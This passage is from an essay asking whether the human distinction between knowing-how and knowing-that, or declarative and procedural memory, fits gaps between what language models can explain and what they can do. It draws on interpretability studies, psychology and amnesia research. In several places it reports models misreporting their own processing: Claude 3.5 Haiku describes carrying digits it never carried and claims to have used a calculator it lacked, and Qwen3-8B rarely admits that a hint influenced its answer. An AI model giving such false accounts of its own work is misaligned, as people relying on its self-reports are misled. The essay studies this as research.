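# Where the human comparison between knowing how and knowing that breaks down for language models

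## Fact memory and skill memory in people, and how a language model answers

"Knowing how" means being able to do something, while "knowing that" means knowing facts about it. Psychologists explain part of this distinction by two kinds of human memory. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events, which a person can usually put into words. Procedural memory is memory for skills, which a person shows by doing the thing and often cannot describe. Something that looks similar happens in large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. A model may explain a method well but carry it out badly, or carry it out well but misdescribe how. Researchers have borrowed the human distinction to describe this, but they disagree about whether it fits.

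### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the inner workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one part of the study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how the model adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answers 95, and they traced the circuit behind that answer. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out a computation.

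Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the original and traced that instead. They call its 30 million components features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given question, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others, leaving out those that hardly matter. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

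For 36+59, the graph contains two main parallel pathways. One estimates the rough size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. These labels do not quite add up because each stands for a band of values. The other pathway computes only the final digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like one cell of a memorised addition table, feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither result is enough alone, since a sum near 92 could be 90 or 94 and a sum ending in 5 could be 15 or 165. Where the pathways meet, the model outputs 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The method is sensible because the final digit still picks out the correct total when the rough estimate is wrong by as much as four.

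The researchers found this circuit in the imitation, so it is a hypothesis about the real model until they test it there by intervention, which means deliberately changing the numbers inside a model to see what its behaviour depends on. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently gave 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the ones digit of 9+9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, close to the 92 that the same logic predicts. The table-cell feature also helps with text that contains no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volumes count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

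The researchers also asked the model, right after it had answered 95, how it got there. Its self-explanation (a model's statement, on request, of how or why it produced an answer) was that it had added the ones, 6+9=15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3+5+1=9, which is the method schoolchildren learn. This account is partly right, since the circuit does combine the final digits of the two numbers. But the traced circuit has no carrying step, and the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. The change of setting doesn't explain the mismatch, because the researchers traced the sum again inside this conversation and found the same set of features.

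Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, says Claude seems "to be unaware" of its own strategies. That wording assumes that awareness is what Claude lacks. Lindsey and colleagues offer a simpler reason, that a model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text and learns to add by a different process.

The study presents its cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. Its methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that the team tried, and the published examples are the successes. It is safe to conclude from this example that a capable model has added by one method while describing another. But we can't tell from it how often models do this, or whether the newest ones still do it with two-digit sums, since Claude 3.5 Haiku came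 out in October 2024 and is now an old model.

Such a mismatch is called an explain-execute gap, and it can run in either direction. Haiku did the sum correctly but described it wrongly. A model can also state the rule for a calculation correctly and then get the calculation wrong.

### Ryle's chess player

People also have gaps in both directions, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle built an argument on them. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in London, Ryle (1946) complained that philosophers had neglected the everyday difference between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do things. They supposed, he said, that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it.

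Against this Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, can recite them correctly, and still plays stupidly. He could also memorise when each maxim applies and apply that knowledge stupidly, and the same would go for anything further he was taught. If every intelligent act had to follow an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to apply truths cannot consist in knowing more truths. He also recognised the reverse case, in which a sharp pupil argues well without ever having heard of formal logic.

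Snowdon's later presidential address, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether these really are two types of knowledge. It matters more here that Ryle was arguing about concepts and made no claim about how the brain stores anything. Psychologists made such a claim thirty-five years later, based on studies of patients with damaged memories.

### Patients who learn without remembering

In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M., a man whom brain surgery had left unable to form lasting memories of events, could learn to draw while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days without remembering on any of them that he had practised. Because he received spoken instructions every time, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that his case does not separate skill from knowledge. The neuroscientist Larry Squire (2020) recalls in an autobiographical essay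 that researchers long treated motor skills as an exception and continued to think of the rest of memory as one thing.

Squire and his graduate student Neal Cohen then tested a skill that has little to do with the hands, reading mirror-reversed words, in a 1980 paper. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) summarises the design. The study compared eight patients with amnesia to six healthy controls. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that follows thiamine deficiency and usually comes with alcoholism, three had amnesia from electroconvulsive therapy, and one had a brain injury. Participants read aloud from cards that each showed three nouns in mirror writing, and pressed a button when they finished each card. Half of the cards appeared repeatedly and half did not. Participants practised on three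 consecutive days and completed a final block thirteen weeks later.

Both patients and controls became faster at reading new cards as well as repeated ones, and the patients still had the skill after thirteen weeks. But the patients were poor at recognising the words they had read, and repeating a card helped them less than it helped the controls. This is probably because remembering the words on a card helps a person read it, apart from any skill at reading backwards, and the patients had lost much of that help. The group of eight patients was small and mixed, but a 1984 study of eight Korsakoff patients found the same thing.

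Cohen and Squire saw the likeness to Ryle's distinction but took their terms from artificial intelligence. Squire writes that Cohen took the result to the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart and came back with a distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge that had recently appeared in that field's literature. Researchers there regarded the two as equally useful ways to represent information, but Cohen and Squire turned them into a claim about the brain. On their account, declarative memory is open to conscious recollection and amnesia impairs it, whereas procedural memory is embedded in a procedure, shows only when the person carries the procedure out, and survives amnesia. Researchers later found so many other kinds of learning intact in amnesia that Squire came to prefer "nondeclarative" as the umbrella term, which includes skills. People who now apply the terms to language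 models are using them in the field they came from, but with meanings shaped by research on the brain.

Oudman and colleagues describe a Korsakoff patient who practised a method for squaring two-digit numbers over seven sessions. He came to apply it at the same rate as healthy controls, but he could not state it when asked or cope with exceptions to it. This is about the closest the clinical literature comes to Haiku's sum, though unlike the patient, Haiku gave a fluent explanation, which described a method it had not used.

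The other case concerns two patients with severe amnesia, E.P. and G.P., whom Squire's laboratory taught to pick the "correct" object from each of eight pairs. Healthy people learned this in three sessions. The patients needed 36 and 28 sessions, and more than a thousand trials, to reach 95% correct, and even then neither could describe the task. When asked why he was choosing a particular object, G.P. said it was "just jumping out at me". When the experimenters put all sixteen objects together and asked participants to move the correct ones to one side, the healthy people scored 95% and the patients 56% and 50%, no better than guessing. The patients could use what they had learned only in the form in which they had learned it. The feature in Haiku that handles 6 plus 9 is much more flexible, as it is also used for the dates of journal volumes.

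People can lose the ability to describe a skill even without brain damage. In a standard view of learning, skills begin as explicit strategies that a learner follows with effort, and practice turns them into automatic routines. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) traces this view to the psychologists Fitts and Anderson.

### Double dissociation

The mirror-reading result alone doesn't show that people have two kinds of memory. Amnesia could weaken a single memory and spare mirror reading only because it demands less of that memory than recognising words does. To rule this out, researchers needed patients with the opposite profile. The 1984 study also tested ten people with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They recognised the words but did not acquire the mirror-reading skill at a normal rate.

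The best-known demonstration uses a different task, in which participants forecast the weather. On each trial they see one, two or three of four cues and predict rain or sunshine. Each cue goes with each outcome only some of the time, so memorising individual trials is of little use, and people have to rely on something closer to a gut feeling. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients improved on tasks of this type from 50% correct, which is chance, to about 65%, at the same rate as controls.

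Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, then gave a task of this type to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease but no dementia. The amnesic patients learned it normally, though their memory of the training session was severely impaired. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session well but failed to learn the task.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, meaning that one kind of damage impairs task A but spares task B, while another impairs B but spares A. It rules out the objection that learning the cues is merely easier than remembering the session, because then patients who could remember the session should also have learned the cues. Squire draws the stronger conclusion that the brain regions damaged in the two groups support separate learning systems that work in parallel. These regions are the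 medial temporal lobe in amnesia and the neostriatum (part of the basal ganglia) in Parkinson's disease. However, *Sequence-specific procedural learning deficits in children with specific language impairment* cites evidence that medial temporal structures also take part in this kind of classification.

The comparison with language models relies on two claims, one better supported than the other. People can do things they cannot describe, and anyone can check this by observing behaviour. The claim that two memory systems explain this behaviour is an inference from patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Haiku's sum has so far been an example of the behaviour only.

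### How a transformer writes an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output. These weights stay fixed while the model answers questions.

The network represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists layer by layer. The activations change with the text, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next. A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately. In the addition example, attention moves the relevant information about 36 and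 59 to the position from which the model must write the sum. The lookup happens in the MLP layers, whose neurons the traced circuit replaces with features.

After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run, from input to prediction, is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for every token it writes. According to Anthropic, this takes billions of computations per word.

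The software stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In each attention layer, every position produces a key, which is a kind of label, and a value, which holds content. Each position also produces a query, which is compared with the keys at its own and earlier positions. The position then receives an average of the values there, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, later text never alters the keys and values of earlier text, so the software can compute them once and keep them in a key-value cache. After the first pass, which processes the entire question, each new pass processes only the newest token and uses the cache for everything before it.

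Haiku's answer to the sum and its explanation came from one network over many forward passes, not from "one forward pass", as people often say. A single pass wrote the token 95. The user then typed a second question, and the model wrote its explanation of about thirty tokens in about as many further passes. The pass that did the adding had ended well before the model wrote that it had carried the 1.

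The later passes used the same weights and had the text of the conversation, in which the figure 95 was now a given. Through attention, they could also read the cached keys and values from earlier positions, including the position where the rough estimate and the final digit had been combined. If the software discards this cache between messages, the network recomputes it from the text. The cache is an incomplete record because it keeps only what each attention layer turned into a key or a value. Some trace of the original calculation may still be available when the model explains itself, but whether the model uses it would have to be tested by experiment.

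The order also matters, because an explanation written after the answer cannot affect it. The researchers had told Haiku to answer in one word, so it had no room to write out its working first. When a model does write its working first, the digits it has written become part of the input to the pass that writes the total, so the stated method can help produce the result.

### The analogy and three views of it

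In this analogy, a gap between what a model can explain and what it can do resembles the human split between declarative and procedural memory.

Supporters of the comparison mainly cite models that state a method correctly and then fail to follow it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that flawlessly explain how to compare decimals but cannot reliably do it. It calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after neurological disorders in which parts of the brain fail to coordinate. This is a related comparison, but it is based on a different group of patients. Opponents hold that a model learns its explanations and its skills from different training signals, which explains the gap without a second memory system. Others would drop the idea of two memories and ask which of its processes a model can report on and which run automatically.

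## The case for the analogy: models that state a method and fail to follow it

Zhang Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* opens with the question of whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 and put the difference at 0.21, when 9.9 is in fact larger by 0.79. The reason it gave, that "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", supports the opposite answer. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could correctly explain how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points and then comparing digit by digit from the left.

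Supporters of the analogy reason from cases like this one. We normally take a good explanation as a sign of skill, because a person who can teach a method can usually use it. Here the model explains the rule word-perfectly, so the rule must be somewhere in the network, but the model fails to follow it. This seems to support the same inference that psychologists drew from amnesia. In Zhang's view, models develop separate pathways for "knowing about" a procedure and for "executing" it.

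One detail of the example doesn't fit this well. While explaining the method, Claude worked through the same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. So it could make the comparison when it wrote out the steps, but failed when asked only the question.

### Three claims about why the split occurs

Zhang offers three reasons that are meant to work together, and the first concerns representation. A model starts from a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which has to serve every context in which the token occurs. Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small open model, the words "9.11 is a", and it continued with "day", "date", "remembrance" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a" it continued with "number" and "decimal". Zhang concludes that the model cannot treat 9.11 as a pure quantity. But a question about which number is larger provides a mathematical context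 that this prompt lacked. Many models also have no single embedding for 9.11, since they split it into the tokens 9, a point and 11, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The second claim concerns computation. To answer 43 × 78, attention can gather the two numbers and the multiplication sign, but according to Zhang it can only average what it gathers, so the MLP layers have to produce 3354. The MLP layers in question compute piecewise linear functions, which can never equal multiplication exactly, so Zhang concludes that training fills them with memorised pairings of problems and results. This argument is weak because the model doesn't need exact multiplication. It only has to pick the right digits, and a close enough approximation will do that. Zhang grants that a wide enough layer could approximate multiplication over a limited range, but argues that training leads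 it to memorise instead.

The third claim is that nothing in training rewards a model for making its sums follow its explanations. The model learns by predicting the next token, so a text on how to multiply and the line "23 × 17 = 391" are just two texts to continue. This is the most plausible of the three claims, but it does not require the model to have two memories, and opponents of the analogy start from much the same observation.

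To get direct evidence of separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation ("56 × 76 = 4256"), and a short story containing the result. LLaMA2-7B-chat represented each text as a vector. The instructions formed their own clusters on a plot of these vectors, far from the equations and stories, and the distances between the groups' averages showed the same pattern.

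Zhang cautions that the plots use t-SNE, which flattens many-dimensional data into a picture and may lose structure. This caveat doesn't apply to the distances between the averages. A more serious problem is that the "execution" texts already include the answer, so the model had nothing to calculate. Instructions and equations also differ in vocabulary, length and punctuation, so almost any method of representing text would separate them. The plots could look the same whether or not the model used its instructions when it calculated. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to intervene on one ability and see whether the other suffers.

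The name "computational split-brain syndrome" doesn't help much either. Surgeons create split-brain patients by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) quotes the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry's remark that each half seems to have its own learning processes and "its own separate chain of memories". The surgery therefore separates two halves that both learn and remember, rather than memory for facts from memory for skills. Zhang notes that engineers also use "split-brain" for a computer network whose parts have lost contact, and this sense would have suited the argument at least as well.

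### Naming the right strategy in a market

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) adopts the psychologists' terms and quantifies them. Singh tested two OpenAI models on Harold Hotelling's classic economics problem, in which two firms choose where to set up shop and then what to charge, and each customer buys where the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. A good answer has to work backwards from the price competition to the choice of location. Three of the eight questions ask the model to use market data to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. On these, a third model, GPT-5.2, judged separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

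GPT-4.1-mini, which answers without reasoning at length first, identified the right principle in about 30% of its answers but applied one correctly in only one of 135 judgments. GPT-5-mini, which does reason first, identified the right principle 37.0% of the time and applied it correctly 18.5% of the time. Singh then told the models to state their principles and derive predictions from them before deciding. Both of GPT-5-mini's rates were then 25.9%, and Singh concludes that the gap between identifying and applying principles had closed completely.

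That conclusion is too strong. Each rate rests on 27 answers, so correct execution rose from five answers to seven, while correct naming fell from ten to seven. The two rates became equal partly because the model stated the right principle less often. In Singh's results, the gap itself is 14.8% under this instruction, or four answers in 27. Most likely, four answers still named the right principle but applied it incorrectly, while about as many got the execution right without naming the principle.

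The criterion that GPT-4.1-mini almost always failed must be strict, because its answers to one of the three questions averaged 7.72 out of 10 with no special instructions, yet none counted as correctly executed. Naming a principle is also easier than doing the algebra. A student who cites the right theorem and then drops a minus sign shows the same pattern, and we don't take that as evidence of a second memory system. A double dissociation would rule out this difference in difficulty as the explanation, but Singh's study has no task on which the pattern reverses.

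*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a gap between knowing and doing when models reason about other people's beliefs, and the list is also useful for sorting results like these. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or hold the right information without connecting it to its choice of action. Only the last resembles two disconnected memory systems. Singh attributes GPT-4.1-mini's gap to a lack of ability, and GPT-5-mini's to poor organisation that better instructions can fix.

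### Rules that do not become habits

A supporter might reply that these tasks are too hard to reveal anything about memory, and that a better test would use rules simple enough for anyone to follow. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, based on Squire's list of nondeclarative memories. In the part on procedural memory, a model receives a rule and one to three examples. The rule might be that a file command takes its destination before its source, or that a made-up operator Ω means a Ω b = 2a + b². After about ten to fifteen turns of misleading conversation, the model gets a new case, and only its first attempt counts.

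The best of the 17 models scored between 75% and 77%, while five doctoral students in computer science took the same test and made no mistakes. The top five models scored 93.8% on rules about surface format but only 60.0% on protocols that combined several rules. Some systems added an external memory, which stores notes and retrieves them later. One raised the procedural score of its underlying model from 51% to 60%, and another cut it from about 51% to 27%. Supporters of the analogy can fairly take these results as a sign that a model can have a rule on record without acting on it.

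But the test probably doesn't measure procedural memory. The rule stays in the conversation, which is about 500 tokens long, so the model's attention layers can read it again at every step, and the model's weights don't change. This is more like cooking from a recipe than knowing the dish by heart, and a failure looks more like not checking the recipe than failing to learn the skill. The students presumably remembered the rule too, so their perfect score is little evidence of habit. The scoring also considers only what the model does, so it can't show whether a model that broke the rule could still have recited it.

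In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) put the whole procedure in the prompt, so there is no doubt that the model has the rule. Each procedure is a chain of simple sums in which a step may use results from earlier steps. Across 15 models, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% for procedures with five steps to 20% for those with 95. Kimi-K2.5 was among six models that lost more than 55 percentage points, despite having 1.1 trillion weights. Some outputs stopped before finishing the steps, and models that gave a wrong answer almost never corrected it. The result is strong evidence about reliability but weaker evidence for the analogy, because few people could do 95 linked calculations without a slip, however well they understood the instructions.

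### Explaining without doing, and doing without explaining

All of these studies look for models that can explain a method but fail to carry it out, and the decimal, market and rule-following studies find this pattern. The amnesic patients who gave psychologists the idea of two kinds of memory showed the reverse, since they kept the skill.

The nearest human counterpart to a model that explains a method and then fails to follow it is someone who has read the manual but never practised. Both kinds of memory are intact in such a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the comparison with chess, where one may know the rules and still find it very hard to play out a few moves in one's head. Ryle's chess player is a much better match than the Parkinson's patients who failed to learn the weather task, whom a supporter could also cite, because nobody had taught those patients a method they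 could recite.

There is also evidence, though less, of models showing the amnesic pattern, in which they can do something they cannot correctly describe. Haiku's sum is one case. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures a model's command of a language both directly, from its probabilities, and by asking it questions. Models tend to do better on the direct measure, so they have linguistic ability that their answers do not show. Similarly, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to give the rule. In the models, however, the gap shrinks with size. In the Gemma 3 family, for the languages with the most training text, it fell from 0.473 in the model with one billion weights to 0.070 in the one with 27 billion. The paper attributes part of the gap to a mismatch of format, because a raw model that has learned only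 to continue text is poorly suited to answering questions.

A model that explains a method but fails to follow it may simply lack the skill, in which case there is no need to ask where the skill is stored. Psychologists began looking for a separate system because of the opposite case, where a skill is present but misdescribed. Most of the evidence that supporters of the analogy cite is of models failing at methods they can explain, whereas the patients they cite have skills they misdescribe.

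### Disagreement over which part is procedural

Supporters also differ about what the two human memories correspond to in a model. Zhang treats a model's fluent explanation as knowing-that and its calculation as knowing-how. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, liken the entire language model to procedural memory. They argue that training adjusts a model's attention weights through repetition, much as piano practice strengthens connections in the basal ganglia. In their account, this makes the model fluent but unreliable about facts, since it produces what usually comes next whether or not it is true. The model also retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt. They propose adding one module for semantic memory (general knowledge of facts and concepts) and another for learned associations, and leaving the writing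 to the language model.

On this view, the model's perfect explanation of how to compare decimals is a practised routine, like playing a scale on the piano. Zhang would class the same output as declarative, while Wheeler and Jeunen would class it as procedural, and the decimal example can't show which classification is right. Wheeler and Jeunen's comparison fits amnesia better than Zhang's, because a model that keeps its skills but forgets each conversation has something in common with the amnesia patient H.M. But it does not easily explain the facts that models recite correctly, which look more like declarative memory.

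People who build agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps, use the terms "declarative memory" and "procedural memory" in yet another way. In *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), declarative memory holds descriptive facts, such as a user's preferences, and procedural memory holds sequences of actions. An agent that retrieves a written workflow may still skip steps in it, so the paper proposes steering the model's activations rather than giving it more text. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) instead proposes keeping at least some of an agent's procedures in an explicit form that people can inspect and modify. This is sensible engineering, but it applies the term "procedural memory" to something that, unlike most human skills, is open to inspection.

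Researchers can study the problem without the label. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents in simple grid worlds believed about their surroundings and which actions they preferred. They conclude that some failures come from how an agent turns the information it has into action, not from missing information. This is close to what supporters of the analogy claim, but it assumes nothing about memory.

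### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Zhang predicts that the split "will persist across model families and scales" unless architectures change fundamentally. The prediction covers models working without tools and without writing out their reasoning. Zhang expects newer reasoning models to share the problem but leaves testing this to others.

The decimal error now looks more like a local fault than a limit of the architecture. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* traces it to tokenization, which leads the model to compare the pieces after the decimal point, 11 and 9, as if they were whole numbers. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the same kind of error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treats it as a fault that depends on the format of the prompt, and repairs it by intervening in attention. If changing a few components can fix an error, the architecture did not make it inevitable.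 In some cases the model follows the rule it states, but the rule is wrong. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B reasons that .11 exceeds .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

Results on longer arithmetic problems also support Zhang. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Larger models did better but still made many mistakes, so Bie and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will solve the problem. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of the errors.

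The types of error are more informative than their number. Most were misalignments, in which the model shifted one number by a few places, or mistakes in a borderline carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. Together these made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes look largely independent. If each borderline carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a sum with ten borderline carries has about a 90% chance of being right, and at p = 0.1%, about 99%. A system that has a workable method but sometimes slips behaves this way. Better training can then make the model fail only at longer numbers, without a change of architecture, even if it never eliminates the slips.

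Multiplication without written working is evidence against the idea that models can only look up memorised results. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that the open model Qwen3.5-397B, after ten examples, answered 90.6% of such problems correctly. Their main experiments used four-digit numbers, which form 81 million pairs, too many for a model to have met each one in training. Small models do much worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B nearly 17,000 products of up to three digits by four, and it got 56.4% right. But its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this odd-even pattern. In this one model,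 at least, the pattern suggests a calculation that gets some properties of the result right and others wrong, much as Haiku's would if one of its separate estimates of size and final digit failed.

Training can also narrow the gap between a correct judgment and the matching action. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a task in which a model computes scores for three options and then chooses one. It reports that its 7-billion-parameter agent acted on a correct computation 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both rates are poor, and both models computed the scores correctly in fewer than one step in five.

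Some gaps have turned out to be products of the test. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can recall what famous investors believe and reconstruct their step-by-step decision rules. In an early pilot, models scored 16 percentage points lower on procedures than on facts. That drop is gone from the overall score in the current version, which includes models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best models still score only about 0.77 on a stricter measure that checks each step of the investor's procedure, which Chen and Qu take as a remaining procedural deficit. But the models are only describing the procedure, so the shortfall at least partly reflects inaccurate recall.

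The most recent evidence comes from agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, that run experiments in simulated laboratories. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) compares the plan a model writes before a run with the decisions it then makes. Decisions stated in full earned 87% of the available marks, and decisions the plan never mentioned still earned 62%, so the agents often did well on decisions they had not written down. They lost marks on 11 decisions that they had stated in full. In nine of these, they followed the plan but then made mistakes in reading their results or writing the report.

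## The case against: explanations and skills are learned from different signals

Lindsey and colleagues spend only two sentences on why Haiku's explanation of how it adds doesn't match how it actually adds. They suggest that a model learns to explain by imitation but learns to add through backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to make the correct next token more probable, and that this can build circuits no text describes. In its version for general readers, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

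On this account, the same weights can hold both the ability to explain a method and the ability to carry it out, and a model may be better at either one. Its training data may include plenty of text that explains the method and little that trains the skill, or the reverse.

### Two texts about the same sum

Training lowers the sum of −log p over all the tokens in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text includes a school textbook that tells the reader to add the ones, write down the 5 and carry the 1, and a shop's accounts with only the line "36+59=95". Every word of the textbook's instructions adds a term to the sum. In the accounts, the important term is the one for 95. If the model gives 95 a probability of 0.9, that term is about 0.105, whether the model carried the 1, recalled a memorised answer or used Haiku's combination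 of a rough estimate and a final digit.

Two models could both recite the carry method perfectly while one adds by carrying and the other adds as Haiku does. If they give the same probabilities to every token in both texts, they get the same score, so training can't favour the model whose explanation is true. A model doesn't need a working carry to predict the word "carry" in a passage that appears in its training data in thousands of versions, so training need not settle on a single mechanism for both jobs, even if that would save weights.

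Worked examples combine the two kinds of text. A textbook that shows 6+9=15 and then 3+5+1=9 trains the model to produce the 15 and the 9, and the forward pass that produces the total can use both. So the textbook also trains the skill of adding on paper. Haiku's explanation accurately describes this written method, but its one-word answer relied on a different skill, which it would have learned from sums without any working. The same difference may explain Claude Sonnet 4's trouble with 9.9 and 9.11.

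Bare sums also don't determine which method a model learns. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified the entire algorithm and circuit that a transformer uses to add multi-digit whole numbers, including rare edge cases. So a transformer can learn an exact method, and Haiku's mixture of estimate and final digit probably reflects its training more than any limit of the architecture.

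### The usual human explanation, whatever the mechanism

A model's explanation should therefore depend on the task and on what people write about it, and hardly at all on the circuit that performs it. Models that add with helices and models that add with Haiku's two pathways should all describe carrying. A model's self-explanation will be correct only where the usual human account happens to be true of the model.

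The amnesic patients E.P. and G.P. could not describe what they had learned, so one might expect a model with a skill cut off from its descriptions to hesitate or say that it doesn't know. Haiku did neither. A supporter of the analogy can say that Haiku was filling a gap, as some patients do, but then we can no longer use the comparison with procedural memory to predict what the model will say, as we can with the rival account.

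This account also fits another case from Lindsey and colleagues. When they asked Haiku for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. People who write about the cosine of a large number usually do have a calculator, so the claim is likely in human text. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written steps matched the circuit, which did compute the square root of 64. Haiku wrote these steps on the way to an answer, so they are a little different from explanations given afterwards.

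Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report more systematic evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint. They had balanced the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It was right about 96.4% of the answers that stayed the same and 10.3% of those that changed. People seldom write that they chose an answer because of a hint, so a model that imitated human explanations would produce roughly these results, but so would a model that simply had a habit of answering "no change".

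### People also give the usual explanation

A defender of the analogy can reply that people do the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, built from what seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's stated reasons matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually influences people, and that the people explaining their own behaviour were not introspecting.

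In Haiku's case, the training text corresponds closely to the outsiders. Anyone who had never seen Haiku's circuit would also have guessed that it carried the 1. Children learn the carry method at school, too, and an adult who works out 36+59 as 36+60−1 may well recite the school method when asked. If giving the standard explanation regardless of the mechanism shows that a model learned to explain and to add from separate signals, it's fair to ask why the same habit doesn't show this about people.

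In people, the explanation and the skill were once connected. A child says "carry the one" while writing it down, and the teacher marks the steps as well as the total. So an adult's explanation may be out of date, but it usually describes a method the adult once followed, and the present skill may have grown out of that method. Haiku's ability to add in one word could have come entirely from sums with no working shown. The school explanation is therefore somewhat better evidence of how an adult adds than of how a model does, although a person who has found a shortcut can mislead us just as Haiku did.

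People's reports are also better than the stocking experiment suggests. In some experiments, people state how much weight they give to each feature of the options they choose between, and researchers compare the stated weights with those that the choices imply. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest correlation found so far is about 0.80, though other studies, including Nisbett and Wilson's, found much lower ones. What people can report seems to depend heavily on the kind of mental process.

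### Reading about a method can teach it

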